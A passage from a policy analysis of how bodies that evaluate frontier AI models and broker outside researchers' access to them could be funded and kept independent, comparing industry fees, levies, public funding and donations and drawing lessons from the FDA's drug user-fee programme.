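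Two other provisions limit what a developer can gain from a friendly verifier. The verifier must send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, and Commerce can order a further assessment at any time to check the findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on the market for verifiers, including their independence and threats to it.

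The bill's registration fee would cover only the cost of running a register of developers, and the bill would not create a common fund. It also has no easy path into law. Duball wrote at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse on AI and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

### Expertise, speed and steady money

Supporters of both versions expect private money to attract better staff. METR already struggles to match the salaries that AI companies offer, and a government department would have more trouble. Politics can also remove qualified people from a public body. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months as head of the US government's AI centre, and that the administration had replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. An industry-funded body could hire people like Burns freely. That would bring in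 expertise, but also more staff with friends, and perhaps future employers, at the companies they examine.

The argument that these bodies would act faster is stronger for tests than for access. The body Hassabis proposes could replace an outdated benchmark within a quarter. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, Commerce would have 180 days to issue its first rules through public notice and comment, and the largest developers would have to retain a verifier within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. But private control does not guarantee researchers quick answers, as applicants to OpenAI's own programme found in 2024.

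Developers can afford to pay. A twenty-person intermediary would need roughly $9.2 million a year before computing costs, or about $1.5 million from each of the six companies that signed the September accord if they split it equally. A developer that only just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so its share would be less than 0.05% of that. Members are therefore unlikely to leave because of cost. They are more likely to leave over a dispute about a researcher's findings, and dues are steady only if members cannot leave for that reason.

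In a market where the law requires every large developer to hire a verifier, verifiers as a group will have a steady income regardless of legislative budgets. A particular verifier's income is much less secure. Few companies earn more than $5 billion and spend $10 billion on AI over three years, so a verifier that lost one client could lose a large part of its revenue.

### Where an access intermediary would fit

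Inside Hassabis's proposed body, an intermediary could be a department that gave outside researchers access to models the body already held. Much of the expensive work would already be done, since the body would need secure computers, vetted staff and confidentiality agreements with each developer for its own tests. Its strongest advantage would come in the mandatory stage, when it would decide whether a model can enter the US market and could make research access a condition of membership. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute lack that power.

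Thirty days is enough for standard tests but short for a university study, so researchers would need continued access after release. Some would also want to show that the body's own tests had missed something, which its managers might not welcome. A separate committee, with no members from industry or the testing staff, could choose the projects. Developers could object on specific security grounds but would have no vote.

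The FRONTIER Act would give outside researchers narrower access. A verifier would have a legal right of access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, and could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialist organizations. A university biosecurity group could therefore examine a frontier model as a subcontractor, under the same confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier. But the group would be answering the verifier's questions, and the section on verifiers gives subcontractors no right to publish their own results. This arrangement would not help researchers who want to study how a model represents concepts internally.

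A legislature could go further by licensing intermediaries in the same way as verifiers and requiring developers to retain one and give it access for independent research. A developer that could choose among several intermediaries would have a reason to pick the one that admitted the fewest critics, and the researchers shut out would not be the intermediary's customers. Letting researchers choose the intermediary, while the developer paid a fixed fee to each licensed one, would remove most of that incentive. It would also remove much of the market, because intermediaries would compete for researchers instead of developers.

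### The charge of self-dealing

Hassabis runs part of a company that would pay for his proposed body and submit models to it, and critics soon pointed to conflicts of interest. Kahn quotes Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who thinks self-regulation is "not viable", and another analyst, Carmi Levy, who called the plan a "self-serving roadmap". Critics have similarly complained that FINRA is lenient towards the brokerages that fund it.

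Hassabis's main safeguard is an independent majority on the board, together with federal supervision. That majority would be a strong safeguard if its members controlled the budget and the tests. But he has not explained who would appoint them, and eminent scientists who met a few times a year might defer to a permanent staff drawn from the companies.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, responds to the charge of capture by arguing that government is open to it too. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. He says the Treasury's version of a FINRA for AI would report to a Treasury official, whereas Bloomberg describes a body under the SEC. Either way, he expects the president to control it. An industry-funded body independent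 of the president could then be less captured than one the president controls.

His alternative is a written standard and a corps of auditors to check developers against it. He noted that California had just registered AI inspectors and asked what standard they were supposed to apply. He offers international accounting as a precedent. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973, and the committee remained a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize its rules unless that changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its full-time members had given up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it.

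This is a better reply than a promise of good intentions, because it shows an industry continuing to pay for a body it no longer ran. But the accountants gave up control only when a regulator withheld something they wanted. The White House accord puts no comparable pressure on AI developers. In Hassabis's mandatory stage, federal officials could apply such pressure by refusing to recognize the body's tests until its board was independent.

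The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat that a verifier will lose its licence. That threat works best when a failure is visible, such as when an approved model contributes to a serious accident. An intermediary that quietly turned away awkward researchers would cause no accident and leave little evidence. Its licence would have to depend on something outsiders could check, such as a published list of refused applications with reasons, and perhaps a right of appeal to someone developers do not pay.

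According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who leads research at the nonprofit LawZero, accepts the practical argument for starting with voluntary arrangements, but wants a precise plan for making them mandatory and independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards. The same approach would suit an intermediary that needed developers' cooperation to get started. Its founding agreement could set a date for industry members to leave the board while their companies keep paying, but someone outside the industry would need the power to enforce that date.

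## The case for keeping developers' money out

Some people object to developers funding an intermediary even if they have no seats on its board. They think a body that evaluates frontier models, or gives researchers access to them, should be funded by taxes or donations and take no money from the companies that build the models. Few writers propose this as a rule for the whole field. The idea appears mostly in the donation policies of particular evaluators and in plans for governments to test models themselves.

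### Pressure without threats

Developers' money could influence which projects an intermediary supports even if developers behave well. Supporters of a levy already warn that staff may steer towards topics less likely to upset donors before any donor makes a threat. This influence would also be hard to detect. A director with room for one more project may sincerely believe that studying how a model represents grammar is better science than studying how easily its safety filters fail, and an inspector who later reviewed the files would find nothing wrong.

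A ban on result-dependent pay, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, still leaves auditors with a reason to please developers, because they may hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but under the White House accord developers are due to hire their own auditors by the same date. Refusing developers' money would remove the concern about being rehired, though a body that needs access to a developer's next model would still have a reason to avoid offending that developer.

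A levy protects a researcher from any single developer, but opponents of industry money can reply that frontier AI has too few payers for this to be enough. Suppose a levy raises $50 million a year from five developers in equal shares. If one of them persuades the legislature to halve the rate, it saves $5 million a year, so a $1 million lobbying campaign pays for itself even if the other four contribute nothing. With 1,000 equal payers, each would save only $25,000, and none would fund the campaign alone. Even $5 million is small for companies that spend billions on AI, so money is probably a weak motive. A developer that disliked the body's work would have a stronger one, and a fight over the rate would be a convenient way to act on it.

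Direct payment is also a problem when an auditor has few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each, and would need seven to fall below 15% and ten to reach 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also serve other kinds of company.

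An industry-funded body could lose the public's trust even if its funding never influenced its findings. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the confidential evidence behind a favourable report but can see who paid for it, and readers of drug trials already discount sponsored studies for this reason. In their Council on Foreign Relations article of July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They also expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as an arbiter of international standards. The credit-rating comparison is imperfect, because the agencies lost trust after many of their ratings proved badly wrong. The prediction about governments is more persuasive, since they would have to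 defend the body's verdicts to their own voters.

### Testing at public expense

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which the US government's AI centre, then known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would test the strongest models before release and developers would hire private auditors every year. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned why the proposal needed private auditors. Governments delegate inspections when there are too many for officials to handle. With roughly five frontier developers, officials could do the work themselves, perhaps sooner, and the arrangement would be harder to capture because the examined company would not pay the examiner. Having so few developers also makes a levy easy to lobby against.

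*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar view by comparing nine oversight regimes, including aviation safety, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a few firms dominated the market. For AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance checks and simple benchmarks. The comparison did not measure whether public auditors did better work than private ones.

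The UK's AI Security Institute is the main working example. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has over 100 technical staff. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. But DSIT (2025) planned to reduce the institute's budget from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million a year until 2029–30, enough "to maintain current operations". That was a 9% cut before inflation, while developers were releasing stronger models and the institute had more to test.

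The government changed course a year later, in October 2026, and promised the institute an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money covers the three remaining years of the plan, the annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. The increase followed security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had put governments under pressure to act. This gives some support to the case for public funding, but a budget that rises after an incident may also fall when ministers' attention moves elsewhere.

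Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that CAISI operated with substantially fewer resources than its British counterpart. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects scarce experts and secure computing to strain that budget more than the cost of running tests. At AVERI's budgeted cost per employee, $100 million would pay for about 215 people. Stein and colleagues think a country the size of the United States may need hundreds of auditing staff, so the sum is plausible, but a draft bill does not provide any money.

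Underfunding a public testing body could help developers as much as capturing it would. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish testing by a legal deadline. Khan objects that the testing requirement would then be weakest when the centre was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Without one, developers would benefit from a small CAISI budget even though they contributed nothing to it.

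Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants government examiners to have dedicated funding from the start. Its paper *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes permanent teams modelled on those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. ARI expects the work to eventually outgrow these teams, at which point accredited private verifiers would help. Developers would pay for the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, with a cap on the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one company.

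Governments also have their own interests. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents a single package meant to both scale up domestic AI firms and protect the country from threats. DSIT, which funds the AI Security Institute, also set up a Sovereign AI Unit backed by up to £500 million. The department can therefore want the industry to do well even if no developer funds the institute.

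In the United States the concern, as Gadinis argued, is more about presidential control. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by a voluntary industry fee, that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Assigning the auditors would make them more independent, but because developers could decline to pay the fee, the funding would be about as insecure as donations.

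Sharing the cost among several governments would remove some of the political risk. Daws (2026), in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, reported that New York had opened a research centre at a public university to test frontier systems independently. An access intermediary could be housed at a similar institution and draw on state, federal and foreign money, so that no single legislature could close it.

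### Living on gifts

AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes audits, accepts API credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of an interview with AVERI's co-founder. Brundage lists foundations, individuals and companies among its funders in *The Launch of AVERI*, but no frontier developer, and says that no donor provides a majority of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered credits.

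AVERI's rule would protect an access intermediary less well than it protects AVERI, a think tank that runs some pilot audits and could do much of its work without credits. An intermediary exists to let researchers use models, and credits might be its largest input. A developer that stopped supplying them could halt dozens of projects without cutting any cash. Public bodies are also tempted to accept credits. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would offer up to £200 million in model credits to a British biosecurity initiative. That is more than three times the AI Security Institute's planned annual budget, although credits cost a developer much less than their list price.

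Other organizations set different limits on developers' money. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropy to keep its independence. Epoch AI says in *Our funding* that most of its money comes from grants and donations, but that it also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google.

METR seems to have tightened its policy on gifts from individual employees of AI companies. Barnes, who leads METR, wrote that it was open to such gifts as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as one example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now rules these gifts out on its website.

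AVERI still takes donations from non-executive employees and former employees of frontier developers. Kahn quotes Brundage as saying that these donors "would love to see more accountability", and they may well know more than anyone about where a company's safety work is weak. But many of them probably own shares, and a damaging audit could reduce the value of those shares. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in a company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. An intermediary could ask its donors to disclose their shares too.

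The problem extends to the field's largest donors. Jaan Tallinn, who helped set up the AI Safety Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune is behind Coefficient Giving, were both early investors in Anthropic. Neither man speaks for Anthropic, but an evaluator that refuses the company's money and accepts theirs still has an indirect financial tie to it. Companies that don't develop frontier AI can also have a stake. The AI Underwriting Company, which donates to AVERI, writes standards for AI insurance and would benefit if audits against those standards became common.

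Gifts can also stop. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, stopped most of its operations and laid off most of its staff in June 2025 for lack of funding. To start again, it needed about $150,000 a month, with at least six months' money in hand, or only about $900,000. If an intermediary closed in the same way, researchers would lose access in the middle of their projects.

An endowment would avoid this, but it would have to be large. A twenty-person intermediary needs about $9.2 million a year before computing costs. If it spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need an endowment of $230 million, more than three times the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months.

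### Dividing the work by source of money

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would split three functions among different organizations with different funding from the outset, and keep developers' money out of only the most sensitive function. The right-hand column below applies their division to an access intermediary.

| Function | Who would pay | Who would do the work | Equivalent in an access intermediary |
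|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications, which define "safe" and "tested" | Neutral funders, with nothing from AI companies | Not settled | Rules on who gets access and what they may publish |
| Shared testing tools | Developers | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which builds common AI benchmarks | Secure computers and interfaces to each model |
| Evaluation | Not settled | Public-interest institutions, such as the research organization RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group | Choosing projects and carrying out the research |

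This plan is attractive because the most sensitive work is also cheap. Five people could write and maintain an intermediary's access and publication rules for about $2.3 million a year at AVERI's rates, which a few foundations could cover. Developers would pay for the computers and interfaces, which account for most of the expense. The plan would also protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights, which make up much of the research an intermediary would support. The reasoning is that the public probably would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies feared.

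But developers can also gain influence through shared tools. Khan criticised OpenAI's proposal on the grounds that whoever shapes a benchmark shapes what counts as dangerous, even when a public body publishes it. The same concern applies to an intermediary, where the interface determines which of a model's activations a researcher can read. If developers both paid for and designed the interface, they could leave out whatever they did not want anyone to study. The neutral body would therefore have to specify what the interface must expose, and someone independent would have to test whether it did.

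Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also want each developer to commit money and model access for several years in the same agreement, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. The access would include unreleased models that the company uses internally. This would help an intermediary more than a cash donation of any size, because researchers could plan studies that outlast a single model. But when the agreement came up for renewal, the intermediary could lose both its money and its access, and the developer could use both as leverage. Staggering the dates, so that no two developers' agreements ended in the same year, would limit the damage.

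People who want no industry money could keep the access commitment and drop the payment, with taxpayers or foundations covering the budget. Developers would lose no money by signing, but they would still need a reason to sign, and without a law requiring access, these neutral funders would have little to offer them.

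## Did drug-company fees change the FDA's decisions?

Supporters and opponents of industry funding both make predictions about how a developer-funded body would behave. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, has more than thirty years of experience to compare with those predictions. A 1992 law lets it charge companies for its reviews. The fees paid for more staff, but the FDA also accepted review deadlines and began to negotiate its goals with the industry every five years. An access intermediary could copy one of these changes without the others, so it matters which of them affected the FDA's decisions.

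### How the fees work

The law is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, or PDUFA. A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug, and then a programme fee every year for each approved product. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the rates for the last two fiscal years, which begin on 1 October:

| Fee | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
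| Application that needs clinical data (evidence from trials in people) | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application that does not need clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Programme fee, per product per year | $442,213 | $416,857 |

The application fee is an ordinary user fee, but the programme fee works more like a levy, because a company owes it whether or not it asks the FDA for anything that year. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five per approved application, so the maker of a drug sold in five strengths pays about $2.1 million a year in programme fees. The FDA charges no application fee for a drug designated for a rare disease unless the application also covers a more common disease. It can also waive the fee for a small company's first application.

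These rules give the FDA little financial reason to favour either approval or rejection. The application fee is due on submission, so the FDA has the money before it decides. If it rejects the drug, the company can resubmit without paying again. An approval does bring in a new programme fee, but this adds little to the FDA's income because it mostly spreads the bill across more products. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the FDA sets its rates by comparing the resources it needs with the number of applications it expects. Its base fee revenue rose by almost 6% for fiscal year 2027, to about $1.5 billion, while all three rates in the table fell.

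Congress still has some control over the fees. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, notes that by law the fees supplement appropriations for drug review and cannot replace them. Without this rule, Congress could cut tax funding by as much as the companies paid, and the FDA would gain no reviewers. Companies also owe each year's programme fees only after Congress passes an appropriations act allowing the FDA to collect them. The FDA's fees therefore lack the protection from politics that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted for fees on AI developers.

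The ban on replacing appropriations with fees has not kept the two in balance. In 2008 fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The base fee revenue for 2027 is more than twice that entire budget, before adjusting for inflation. Appropriations would have had to grow from about $340 million to about $1.5 billion to keep the split even. Fees very probably cover well over half of the cost now.

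### Deadlines in return for money

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained more about its slowness than its rejections. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes PDUFA as a bargain in which the industry paid for more staff and expected quicker decisions. The FDA now has six months to review a priority drug, meaning one with special therapeutic value, and since 1997 it has had ten months for most others.

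The FDA's commitment in 2008 was to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, whether it approved or rejected them.

Even so, reviewers have good reason to focus on deadlines. Carpenter and his co-authors point out that anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and that the resulting budget cut would be quick and certain. The harm from a poor decision is hard to measure and may take years to appear, if it appears at all. An agency that weighs the two will tend to put its deadlines first, even if nobody from the industry asks it to relax its standards.

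The FDA sets out its deadlines and other commitments in a commitment letter, also called a goals letter. The current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, says it came out of discussions with both the industry and public stakeholders, as Congress requires. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a scholarly critique of the FDA, describes such letters as lists of priorities that the agency offers in exchange for fees. The current one included more than 200 new staff for the centres that review products, and new kinds of meeting that would let companies talk to the FDA earlier and more often.

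### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022, and the current authority expires on 30 September 2027.

The FDA prepares for a renewal by holding two sets of talks. In May 2025 it invited patient and consumer groups, health professionals and academics to join periodic consultation meetings (FDA, 2025). It negotiated separately with the industry. According to RAPS, three trade associations represented the industry: PhRMA and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), which speak for drug and biotechnology companies, and the Consumer Healthcare Products Association. Minutes of a two-hour session in February list only FDA and industry participants (FDA, 2026). Topics included the FDA's dealings with applicants and how to complete more reviews in a single round.

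Patient and consumer groups saw an overview of the proposed agreement on 20 April. According to the FDA (2026) summary of that meeting, some worried that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety. They also objected that the agreement had no measures of public health to show whether the fees were producing faster, safer drugs. Several criticized the exclusion of independent researchers from the FDA's meetings with industry about medicines already on the market. One month later, the FDA told the groups in a half-hour meeting that its negotiations with the industry had closed (FDA, 2026).

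The FDA published the proposal on 14 August. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes several changes to reviews. The FDA would give priority to questions about the design of a drug's most important trials, so that companies could start them sooner. An outside assessor would study why some applications need more than one round of review. If inspectors found problems at a factory, the FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months, to give the company time to fix them.

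The proposal would also halve the fee for applications that include data from an early-stage US trial begun after 1 October 2027, and limit the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States. These terms fit the Trump administration's wish to bring drug development to the United States at least as well as they fit the industry's interests. A negotiated fee can therefore serve a government's unrelated aims as well as those of the companies that pay it.

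The agenda in the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026) listed both an FDA official and a BIO vice-president as presenters of the changes to drug review at the 16 September meeting. The comment period closed a month later. The FDA must now consider the comments, make any revisions and send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, by the law firm Akin. Congress would then have about eight months to pass a law before the current authority to collect fees ends.

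### More staff, faster reviews

Reviews have become much faster since 1992. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce writes that the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application when Congress passed PDUFA. The median approval time is now 12 months for a standard drug and 8 months for a priority one. In 1992, 70% of new medicines reached patients in another country first, whereas about 70% now win their first approval in the United States. The comparison of review times somewhat overstates the improvement, because the older figure is an average, which a few very slow reviews can raise, while the newer ones are medians. But the choice of statistic alone does not explain such a large gap. Olson, who studied the programme's first decade, put the increase in review speed at 50%.

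The Chamber credits PDUFA, and the law certainly helped. But comparing the years before and after 1992 cannot show which part of the law helped, because the new staff, deadlines and negotiations all came in together.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) analyzed 843 new drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, relating review time to the number of FDA staff and to features of the company that applied. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than its source. HealthDay reported that staff numbers had already been rising for about five years before the fee law took effect. This makes the finding more convincing, because the study covered staff growth both with and without fees.

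This is the best evidence that taxpayer funding would have sped up reviews as much as fees did. But it comes from an observational study of a period when much else changed, including the drugs and the political pressure on the FDA to approve them. The estimate also cannot hold at every staffing level, since at 3.3 months per 100 people, about 900 hires would reduce a 29-month review to nothing. The study measured how long reviews took, not whether the decisions were good.

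Faster reviews were worth a great deal to the companies. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that PDUFA raised producers' surplus, roughly their profit, by $11 billion to $13 billion. Even the lower figure is about 32 times what fees contributed to drug reviews in 2008. Patients also benefit when a useful drug arrives sooner, and the deadlines were meant partly to benefit groups representing people with serious diseases. The companies' gain therefore doesn't show that anyone else lost, but it does explain why the industry has supported paying the fees for so long.

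### Approvals just before the deadline

Whether the deadlines did harm is harder to determine, and researchers have argued about it since 2008. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) examined approval times and withdrawals from the market. Withdrawals are an incomplete measure of safety, because a drug with a serious side effect often stays on sale with a stronger warning. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn therefore counted both withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind, in a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

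Carpenter and his colleagues compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with all the others. In the original results, 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had one of these severe safety problems, against 3% of the rest. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but replied that the FDA's own records were also missing many. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the revised figures, which KFF Health News reported that July, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had such a problem, against 5% of 226 others. All the drugs were approved between 1993 and 2005.

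After the corrections, the rate in the near-deadline group was three times the rate in the other group, down from nearly five times, so the main finding still held. But the revised percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other, so a dispute over a handful of warning labels could change the result. If four of the 13 had been coding errors, and the researchers had overlooked four warnings in the other group, the rates would have been about 10% and 7%.

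The deadlines may not have caused this pattern. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, while a drug with worrying trial results takes longer and is more likely to still be under review when the deadline arrives. The drugs approved near the deadline might therefore have been riskier from the start, and more review time might not have revealed anything.

The larger study that Carpenter published with three political scientists in 2012 tried to deal with this. They expected the deadline to produce a distinct bulge in decisions, so they compared the period just before a deadline with the periods on either side, and with the same point in reviews from before the law, when the FDA had no deadline. If difficult drugs simply took ten months, decisions should also have clustered at ten months in the 1980s, and drugs approved after the deadline should have turned out worse than those approved just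 before it, because they had taken even longer.

Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals did cluster before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees, the outside experts it consults on some drugs, suggested that this was because the FDA works out what the label should tell doctors and how to manage known risks in the last weeks of a review. A reviewer short of time may do this part badly even if the decision to approve was right. The arrangement may also have hurt some companies, since a hurried label can lead to a damaging warning later.

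They called the association causal only with the usual warnings about observational data, and they accepted that deadlines could still do more good than harm if faster access helped enough patients.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the safety finding in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). When they reran the regressions with corrected data and additional variables, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also challenged the 2008 study, was defending his own agency's record, and Carpenter was defending his own earlier work.

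In the summary of their comment, they dispute the link with safety but not the finding that approvals piled up before deadlines. A loss of statistical significance does not show that the effect was zero, since severe safety problems are rare and small samples can easily miss a real difference. It seems fair to conclude that deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. They may also have affected the quality of those decisions, but this is unproven.

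This research helps separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the fees. Once PDUFA was in force, the same fees and largely the same staff supported every drug's review, so neither can readily explain why drugs approved just before a deadline would turn out worse than drugs approved a few months earlier. If the harm is real, the deadline is the most likely cause, and a deadline that Congress imposed on a fully tax-funded FDA could have caused the same harm.

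### The industry's place at the table

No study of this kind isolates the effect of the negotiations. They happen once every five years and their results apply to every drug at once, so researchers have no comparison group of drugs whose makers stayed out of the talks. The 2003 study comes closest to testing for favouritism, because it included each applicant's size and how much it had paid the FDA. But that could only show whether big payers did better than small ones, not whether the industry as a whole had persuaded the FDA to become more accommodating.

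People who know the FDA well disagree about whether the fees changed its decisions. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen told POGO, a group that investigates waste and abuse in government, that he thought the fees had tilted the agency towards protecting the industry. David Kessler, the commissioner who helped establish the fees, said that "on balance, the FDA is stronger" because of them, but warned that "subtle biases and effects could creep into the system". *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links the fee laws to a more cooperative relationship between the agency and the industry. Cooperation can help patients if companies learn early that their trials are too small, but it harms patients if reviewers become reluctant to deliver bad news.

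The contents of the agreements are better evidence than people's impressions. Their goals are mostly about how quickly the FDA responds and how often it meets companies. Consumer groups have asked for goals that measure patients' health, and were still asking in April 2026. A critic would expect this pattern from capture, but it doesn't demonstrate industry influence. PDUFA's stated purpose has always been timely review, which could also explain the goals, and response times are much easier to measure than the effect of a faster review on public health.

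Still, the companies wanted deadlines, and the FDA's need for their money gave the industry a way to get them. If Carpenter and his co-authors are right about safety, the negotiations did some harm through the deadlines, without any company asking for a particular drug's approval. Even then, the fees would deserve only part of the blame, because patients with few treatments were also lobbying for speed.

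In the debate over an "FDA for AI", the FDA's record neither proves nor refutes the AI Now Institute's warning about capture through funding, because that warning is about the fee negotiations. The record gives stronger support to the Ada Lovelace Institute's case for fees as a steady source of money, since more money did allow the agency to hire the people it needed. Neither view settles whether AI developers should pay, but together they suggest separating the payment from the negotiation.

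### What an access intermediary could copy

An intermediary does not approve products, so the closest equivalent to an FDA deadline would be a promise to developers about the timing of its studies. A fee law might, for example, require the intermediary to finish research on an unreleased model before launch, or to answer a developer's redaction requests within a week. Developers would value both promises because a delayed launch costs them sales.

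If an intermediary had 30 days with a new model, the longest period in Hassabis's proposal, and researchers finished their experiments on day 25, they would have five days to check the results, let the developer look for trade secrets and write down what the study could not establish. Work at this late stage seems to have suffered at the FDA. The developer would notice and complain about a missed deadline, but an important caveat missing from the report might go unnoticed for years.

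A rushed study of an AI model would usually do less harm than a rushed drug approval, because nobody relies on a research paper to decide whether to use a model the way they rely on a label to decide whether to take a drug. Researchers can also keep studying a model after its release. The risk would be greater if a law made release depend on the study, or if a developer could advertise a short report that found no problems as proof that its model was safe.

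When a review runs late, a drug company has to keep waiting, whereas OpenAI's proposal for federal testing would let a developer go ahead. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead. The proposed three-month extension for factory problems is a useful precedent because it gives reviewers more time in defined circumstances without allowing an open-ended delay.

Deadlines that protect researchers are less worrying, because the people who benefit from them don't pay the fees. An intermediary could aim to answer 90% of applications for access within six weeks, the longest wait that OpenAI's applicants faced in 2024. Staff rushing to meet the target might still admit a careless researcher who leaked a developer's secrets, but the 10% allowance would let them spend longer on difficult cases. If the intermediary also published the date of each decision and any security problem that followed,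 outsiders could check whether decisions clustered before the deadline, as Carpenter and his co-authors did with drugs.

A fee with no promises about speed would keep the money for staff, which is the part of PDUFA with the best evidence behind it. Such a fee would be politically difficult. Drug companies accepted fees because quicker reviews were worth billions of dollars to them, and AI developers would get nothing similar from research that might embarrass them. A legislature could compel payment. It could also offer developers commitments that do not affect the findings, such as yearly security audits, published accounts or hiring reports like those the FDA posts every quarter.

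The five-year expiry date would be more dangerous for an intermediary than it is for the FDA. If PDUFA lapsed, reviews would slow down and drug companies would lose sales, so their lobbyists urge Congress to renew it on time. Developers would lose little if a levy for outside research lapsed, so they would have good reason to let it lapse or to demand concessions for supporting its renewal. A levy that continued at its last rate until the legislature voted to change it would remove this bargaining power. The legislature could still review the intermediary's work every five years without making its funding depend on the outcome.

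The rule that stops fees from replacing appropriations would be harder to copy for AI, because foundations provide most of the money for outside AI research and no law can oblige them to keep giving. A legislature could at least promise that the levy won't replace what it already spends on bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It should probably set a minimum for that spending in real terms or as a share of total funding, since the FDA's experience suggests that fees can outgrow tax money even when they cannot replace it.

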